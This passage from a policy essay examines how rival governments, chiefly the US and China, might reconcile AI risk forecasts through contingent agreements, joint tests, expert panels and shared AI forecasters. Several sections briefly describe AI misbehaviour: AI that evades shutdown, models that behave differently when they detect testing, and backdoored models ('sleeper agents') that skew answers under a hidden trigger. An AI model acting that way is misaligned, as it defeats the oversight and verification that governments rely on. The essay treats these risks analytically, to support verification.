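The two sides of this debate mostly describe different situations, and the one Slantchev and Tarar describe is closer to a contest over AI. Either government can speed up its own program without the other's consent, and neither can be sure how the other will respond. A shared forecast would remove one obstacle to a deal, but neither government could learn from it how much risk the other would accept.

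### From forecasters to governments

Convergence should be harder for governments than for the forecasters, because much of governments' evidence is secret and AI is harder to observe from outside than most weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a state can count its rival's military equipment from satellite images and estimate the capacity of its data centers, but can't easily tell which algorithms run there or what the resulting AI can do. Judging a rival's AI is even harder when companies keep their best models to themselves. Even within the United States, Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

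Officials also have interests that forecasters lack. An agency that counters a foreign threat gets a larger budget if the threat looks serious, while a ministry that promotes industry may prefer to hear that the danger is small. Governments can also gain by misreporting their views. A state that privately fears a catastrophe might say it doesn't, so that its rival will offer more in return for its cooperation.

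Other differences favor governments, which have more at stake than a forecasting prize and can keep talking for years. In *The Beijing Brief* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, a participant named Edelman described a dialogue on AI in national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University had led for seven years. He said it rested on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. NCUSCR's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that unofficial American and Chinese delegations recognized AI risks that neither country could address alone. But neither example shows that anyone's forecasts converged.

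Governments can also decide together what they need to know, pay for an experiment and watch it, whereas the forecasters in 2023 could only wait for events. Results from individual forecasters provide little evidence about what governments could achieve through such experiments. They probably overstate what governments would achieve by discussion alone, since the forecasters had fewer reasons to conceal things.

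### The Team B exercise

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outside experts examine the secret intelligence behind the agency's yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, to see whether they would reach the same conclusions as its own analysts. A board of presidential advisers had complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another the quality of Soviet air defenses. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the one usually called Team B.

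Team B concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority over the United States and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA's analysts were less sure that Soviet leaders considered this a realistic goal. Both groups had the same files, so private information can't explain the difference. They disagreed about what the weapons program implied about Soviet intentions. Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

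Some of Team B's reasoning was poor by any standard. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of tracking submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. That was possible, but the lack of evidence should have made Team B think it at least slightly less likely. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. The CIA's record was not good either. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces.

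The organizers chose Team B's members for their darker view of the Soviet Union, so the exercise was not a fair test of whether experts who share evidence agree. But it shows that access to the same secrets doesn't guarantee agreement, even among citizens of one country who have no reason to deceive each other about their strength. It also shows how much a panel's answer can depend on who its members are. The two technical panels caused much less controversy, perhaps because missile accuracy is easier to measure than intentions.

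### Agreements that depend on what happens

Two governments that can't agree on a forecast can still agree on what each will do if a particular event occurs. Such an agreement can suit both of them because their forecasts differ.

Suppose two states are discussing a pause in training more powerful AI. The trigger could be one of the cruxes from 2023, a finding by evaluators before the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. The skeptical state gives this a 1% chance, as the median skeptic did, and the worried state gives it 25%, as the median concerned participant did. The skeptical state would lose 20 points from a pause. The worried state would gain 30, but only if AI of this kind is on the way. These point values are illustrative.

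| Proposal | Expected cost to the skeptical state | Expected value to the worried state |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 20 | 7.5 |
| Pause if evaluators make the finding | 0.2 | 7.5 |

The two states can't agree to pause now, because the worried state would not give up 20 points for something it values at 7.5. But it could offer a concession worth 2 points, perhaps on trade, in return for a promise to pause if evaluators make the finding. The skeptical state would then expect to gain 1.8 points and the worried state 5.5. The disagreement makes this deal more attractive, because if both had put the chance at 25%, the skeptical state would have expected to lose 5 points by promising to pause, and the total gain would have been only 2.5 points rather than 7.3.

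A contingent agreement also tests whether states are sincere. If a government says a dangerous result is almost impossible but refuses to promise any response if it happens, its rival has reason to doubt that the government believes its own forecast.

Disagreement helps only if the state that would bear the cost thinks the finding less likely than the other state does. If it gave the finding a 25% chance and the other gave it 1%, its expected cost would be 5 and the other's expected value only 0.3, so there would be no deal. It also helps if their short-run forecasts differ. Governments whose short-run forecasts were as similar as those of the most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament would have little disagreement to base a deal on, though they could still gain from one if one state valued a pause more than it cost the other.

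A larger problem is that when the event happens, the skeptical state has already received its concession and now has to give up 20 points, so it would gain by breaking its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and considers it a cause of war separate from private information. The states could reduce the temptation by spreading the concession over the pause, so that a government that resumed training would lose the remainder.

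Both sides must also be able to observe the trigger, and neither should be able to manipulate it easily. A government could avoid a dangerous test result by not testing its best models, or by describing a failed shutdown as a software fault. AI systems can sometimes recognize when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result might be weak evidence of safety. Even with a fair test, governments might disagree about what a result implies, as the 2023 participants did. And AI could advance so quickly that evaluators detect the ability only after a pause has stopped being useful.

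### Measuring together and judging separately

Some of these problems would be smaller if both governments ran the measurements. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, based on earth tremors recorded abroad. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a tremor of a given size implied a smaller explosion there. The officials and the seismologists had the same recordings but interpreted them differently. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, so they could compare their methods directly. They then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

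A joint test of AI could reveal more than either side wants to share, including weaknesses that the other could exploit. The two governments could start with models that anyone can download, and agree on how to run and grade a test before deciding whether to apply it to anything secret. This would show whether the governments disagree about the facts or about what the facts imply, though it would not measure the most advanced systems.

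Rival states could learn more from each test by stating in advance what they would conclude from each possible result, as Christiano did in his bet with Yudkowsky. If American officials said that a certain result would double their estimate of the odds of a catastrophe, and Chinese officials said it would leave theirs unchanged, both would know that the test could not settle their disagreement. They could then look for a better test before spending money on the first.

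Each government could also set up its own expert panel, since governments, like the 2023 participants, will probably trust their own side most. The two panels could answer the same questions from the same evidence and publish their probabilities side by side. The probabilities would not need to match, as long as both were high enough to justify the same safety measure.

Team B shows why it matters who chooses a panel's members. A government that wants a particular answer can appoint people who already believe it, and its rival will know this. Each panel could include some known dissenters and publish the spread of its members' answers anonymously. This would make such selection easier to notice but would not prevent it.

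### What the US and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that also announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". China's foreign ministry (2026) reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* that Xi had said the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and exchange views on its risks and benefits.

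The accounts agree less on vocabulary. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry called it AI throughout its account. Before the talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Such a definition would have been more useful for comparing forecasts than a new name for AI.

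Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

The most specific claim about the November meeting came only from the US side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) says that Xi spoke more broadly, saying the two countries should prevent risks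 from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Governments don't need a shared forecast to promise to keep humans involved, because each can make that promise whether it puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% or 25%. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons (Malay Mail, 2026). But neither government can easily check whether a person or a machine made the other's decisions, so the promise would make a poor trigger for a contingent agreement.

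None of these announcements commits the two governments to assess AI's risks together. The dialogue comes closest, but officials can exchange views for years without comparing probabilities or running a test. What the talks cover depends heavily on who attends. At an earlier round in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion veered toward politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

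Competition continued alongside the talks. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week, and that Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up sooner, this may already be a case of mutual optimism.

If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and reported every case through the incident channel, they would share a record of how often AI systems get out of control. They could then commit to certain actions based on the number of incidents, such as a joint investigation after a third serious one in a year, without first agreeing on how likely that was.

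## AI systems as forecasters that both sides might trust

A government may discount an alarming forecast from its rival's experts, since the rival could be trying to slow it down. It might more readily believe an AI system that both governments can question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) gives some reasons people might trust a machine's forecasts more than a human expert's. They expect exact percentages from computers because of science fiction, everyone can consult the same branded product, and they may suspect it less of bias. But the essay is about voters and politicians, not rival states, and its author, Scott Alexander, is pessimistic even about them, because people already repeat claims that they could quickly disprove by asking a chatbot.

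Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt come closer to the international case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people to speed up work on AI for forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification.

Two governments could have such a system make the forecast, but they would then have to trust its judgment. They could instead use it only to look for cruxes and leave the forecasting to people. Or each could give it secret evidence and have it report only a conclusion, but they would then have to trust it to keep that evidence secret.

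### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 90% to look more confident, she expects 0.25, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

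Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, adjusts for difficulty so that it can compare people and AI systems that answered different questions. The forecasting website Metaculus instead gives both the same questions and looks at the probability each gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(AI's probability / professionals' probability)

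If the AI gave the outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the AI scores about −9.5.

Brier scores barely distinguish between forecasts that give an event a very low probability. If a catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get Brier scores of 0.998 and 0.980. On the logarithmic scale, the 1% forecast scores 230 points better if the catastrophe happens and less than one point worse if it doesn't. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, a difference that could decide whether a government accepts a burdensome agreement.

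### How accurate AI forecasters are

Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, which it picks using separate questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
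| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcomes 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a shortfall of about a quarter of one percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

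Results on ForecastBench are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result like the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so they may well be slightly less accurate than superforecasters.

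The superforecaster data in the comparison still date from 2024, though the institute planned a new round for fall 2026. Early rankings can also be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March, but that three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved.

Crowds are harder to beat. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. On the market questions, forecasters can see the current price, which is a crowd's forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it.

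Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has also compared specialists with AI. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists, and its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets the experts' forecasts for six events beside those of three AI systems. The group corrects the experts' medians for a past tendency toward pessimism. Its earlier *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* found that, after this correction, experts broadly agreed with the human forecasters on Metaculus. But one AI system made its July forecasts almost six weeks before the experts' deadline, so a gap between the two could reflect only the news in between. Rival governments would need to agree on the date and the evidence before requesting forecasts.

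### From months to decades

These records cover weeks or months. The spring questions on Metaculus, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, all resolved by May. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main ranking after 50 days. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had no meaningful relationship to their forecasts of risk by 2100. There is no obvious reason why an AI system's short-run accuracy should be more informative.

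Short-run questions may even bias AI systems toward expecting too little change. In the spring, 67% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolved to no. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots are to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a question about next month, but a similar assumption separated the skeptics from the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration, so a system built this way would start out leaning toward the skeptics.

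*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Governments would also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if both sides pause, or if only one does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

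Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a government whether a policy would help. Suppose the US and China would sign a strict AI treaty only after a frightening accident. The chance of catastrophe might then be higher with a treaty than without one, even though the treaty itself makes everyone safer. To test whether AI can separate a policy's effects from the conditions that led to it, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, which they can't do with a real treaty.

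People can check whether long-run forecasts are consistent without waiting for the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Daniel Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking an AI system logically related questions and seeing whether the answers fit together. For example, the answers conflict if the system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent systems also tended to be more accurate once the answers were known. The same check works on a forecast for 2100, but passing it doesn't show that the forecast is right, since one person can start from 0.1% and another from 25% and both be perfectly consistent.

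### When AI systems agree

Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Each matching answer is not necessarily further confirmation.

How much it confirms depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

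effective number = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Ten uncorrelated systems have an effective number of ten. That number falls to 2.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and to 1.6 at 0.6, where adding a thousand more systems would barely raise it.

AI models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used questions with known answers rather than forecasts, but models trained on much the same text probably also share assumptions about the future.

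Metaculus's results also suggest that adding more bots doesn't by itself improve forecasts. The ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals in summer 2026, while Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Most of the extra bots were worse, but more of their errors would have cancelled out if those errors had been independent.

For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the journalist Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots from American, French and Chinese developers to read the polls and betting markets. All ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep it. This informal test is only an anecdote, but it suggests that AI systems can also agree because they have read the same sources.

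The developer's country and the language of the question may matter more on political subjects. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe controversial political figures. The same model's moral assessments differed between English and Chinese, and Western models' assessments differed from those of models built elsewhere. Two governments could cheaply run the equivalent test on forecasts by giving American and Chinese models the same evidence and the same questions in both languages. If the answers changed with the language, neither government would have much reason to rely on them.

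### AI as an organizer of disputes

Finding cruxes requires less trust, and scientists have already tried it in a real dispute. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a disagreement between two camps of psychologists. When people judge a display of faces, they tend to overestimate the share that belongs to an ethnic minority. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it further when that group is also a minority where they live.

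Language models extracted each camp's claims, organized them to show where they conflicted, and drafted experiments that could decide between them. The researchers improved the drafts and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. People overestimated the share of minority faces more when that group was also a minority in their community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

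Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration that had no AI, so the experiments, rather than the AI, may explain most of the result. Still, the contrast with the 2023 forecasters is encouraging, because their cruxes would take years to resolve. An AI system could sort through many more possible cruxes than they did and pick out those that researchers can test this year. But there may be no experiment that could settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

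### Whether people follow an AI's advice

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Some people could consult an AI assistant instructed to forecast well. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no numerical forecasts. Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

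People do use an AI's advice, and on these questions they benefited from it even when the researchers had deliberately made it worse. That is reassuring about the assistants, but people might also follow bad advice on a question where it does harm. They also had little reason to resist the advice, whereas Alexander had more. He asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by monitoring data centers, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that he had rejected an AI forecast the first time one seriously challenged his worldview. An official whose policy depends on the answer would find it at least as easy to reject the forecast.

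### Protocols for reaching agreement

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025), by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, shows how a person and an AI system could reach agreement without being ideal Bayesians. It replaces the common prior with a condition that people can check against a record.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system estimate the same risk for one patient after another. For each patient they take turns giving estimates, and later they learn whether the patient fell ill. The AI meets the condition if about 30% of the patients fell ill among those for whom it said 30% just after the doctor had said 60%, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. The doctor must meet a similar condition.

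If the AI's 30% is right on average in those cases, its average squared error is smaller than the doctor's by the square of the gap between their forecasts. Each reply that differs from the last therefore makes the forecasts more accurate, and since error can't fall below zero, large gaps can't continue indefinitely. For all but a small share of patients, the two forecasts come close after about as many messages as in Aaronson's result. The final forecasts are also more accurate than either the AI or the doctor would have made alone, and the computation is practical, unlike Aaronson's procedure for imitating Bayesians.

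The condition requires many similar cases with known outcomes. Medicine has such cases, and monthly forecasts of cyberattacks or AI test scores could provide them too. The condition can't be applied to an event that happens at most once, such as human extinction, because nobody can check whether a 20% forecast of it was right on average.

Aran Nayebi considers a harder problem in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), where many people and AI systems must approximately agree on many objectives. They may start with different priors, and they construct a common one as they communicate. The paper proves that with enough participants or objectives, they must communicate a great deal to agree, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the amount of communication can grow exponentially.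 Two governments would do better to pick a handful of questions than to seek a shared view of AI in general. They would also have to be willing to adopt a prior that neither started with.

### Carrying conclusions without the evidence

A capable AI model could also act as a trusted third party, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues suggested in 2025. It would read private material from both sides, release only an agreed kind of answer, and keep no memory afterward.

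Suppose two states both start with a 10% probability that a dangerous ability is less than a year away, which is odds of 1 to 9. One has secret evidence with a likelihood ratio of six, and the other has unrelated evidence with a ratio of three. Using only their own evidence, they would reach 40% and 25%. The AI go-between multiplies the starting odds by both ratios and reports odds of 18 to 9, or 67%. Each state can divide that by its own odds to work out how strong the other's evidence was, but it doesn't learn the name of a spy or the design of a model.

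If the states have different priors, the go-between can report just the combined likelihood ratio of 18, and each state can apply it to its own prior. A state that began at 0.1% would then go to 1.8%, and one that began at 25% would go to 86%, so the two would still be far apart after pooling all their secret evidence.

The go-between also can't verify that a document is genuine. A state that wants its rival to slow down could submit forged evidence of danger, so states would still have the incentive to mislead that Fearon described.

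### What a state would have to check

| What a state would want to know | What it can check in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the system accurate over months? | Yes, on new questions that both governments help to write |
| Are both governments using the same system? | Yes, if each has its own copy |
| What evidence did the system receive? | Yes, if both run it on the same fixed file |
| What did the developer train it on? | Partly, if the developer kept suitable records |
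| Has anyone hidden a trigger in it? | Not reliably |
| Is it accurate over decades? | No |

Both governments can confirm that they have the same model by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The developer would have to give them the model, which a company with a valuable secret model would be reluctant to do. The best forecasting systems also consist of more than one model. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Cassi AI's system as writing its own search queries, filtering the results and combining several models' forecasts. A system that searches the live internet could pick up pages that one government had planted, so the two would have to agree on a fixed set of documents.

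Training is harder to inspect. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described ways for a developer to show an inspector what data produced a model. The developer has to cooperate and save records during training.

Nobody can rule out that a forecasting system has a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. A forecasting system could likewise give unbiased answers to every test question but skew its answers about one country's AI program. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical test will find.

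Each government could instead build its own system, and the two governments could then give both systems the same file and compare the forecasts. A trigger planted by one side would not affect the other's system. If the forecasts differed, the governments could remove documents from the file one at a time to find which ones caused the difference. Matching forecasts could still be wrong, because both systems may have learned the same errors from the internet.

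Hidden triggers matter less when the system only suggests cruxes, because a government's own scientists can judge whether a proposed experiment is good, even if a rival built the system. They can't check a forecast for 2100 that way.
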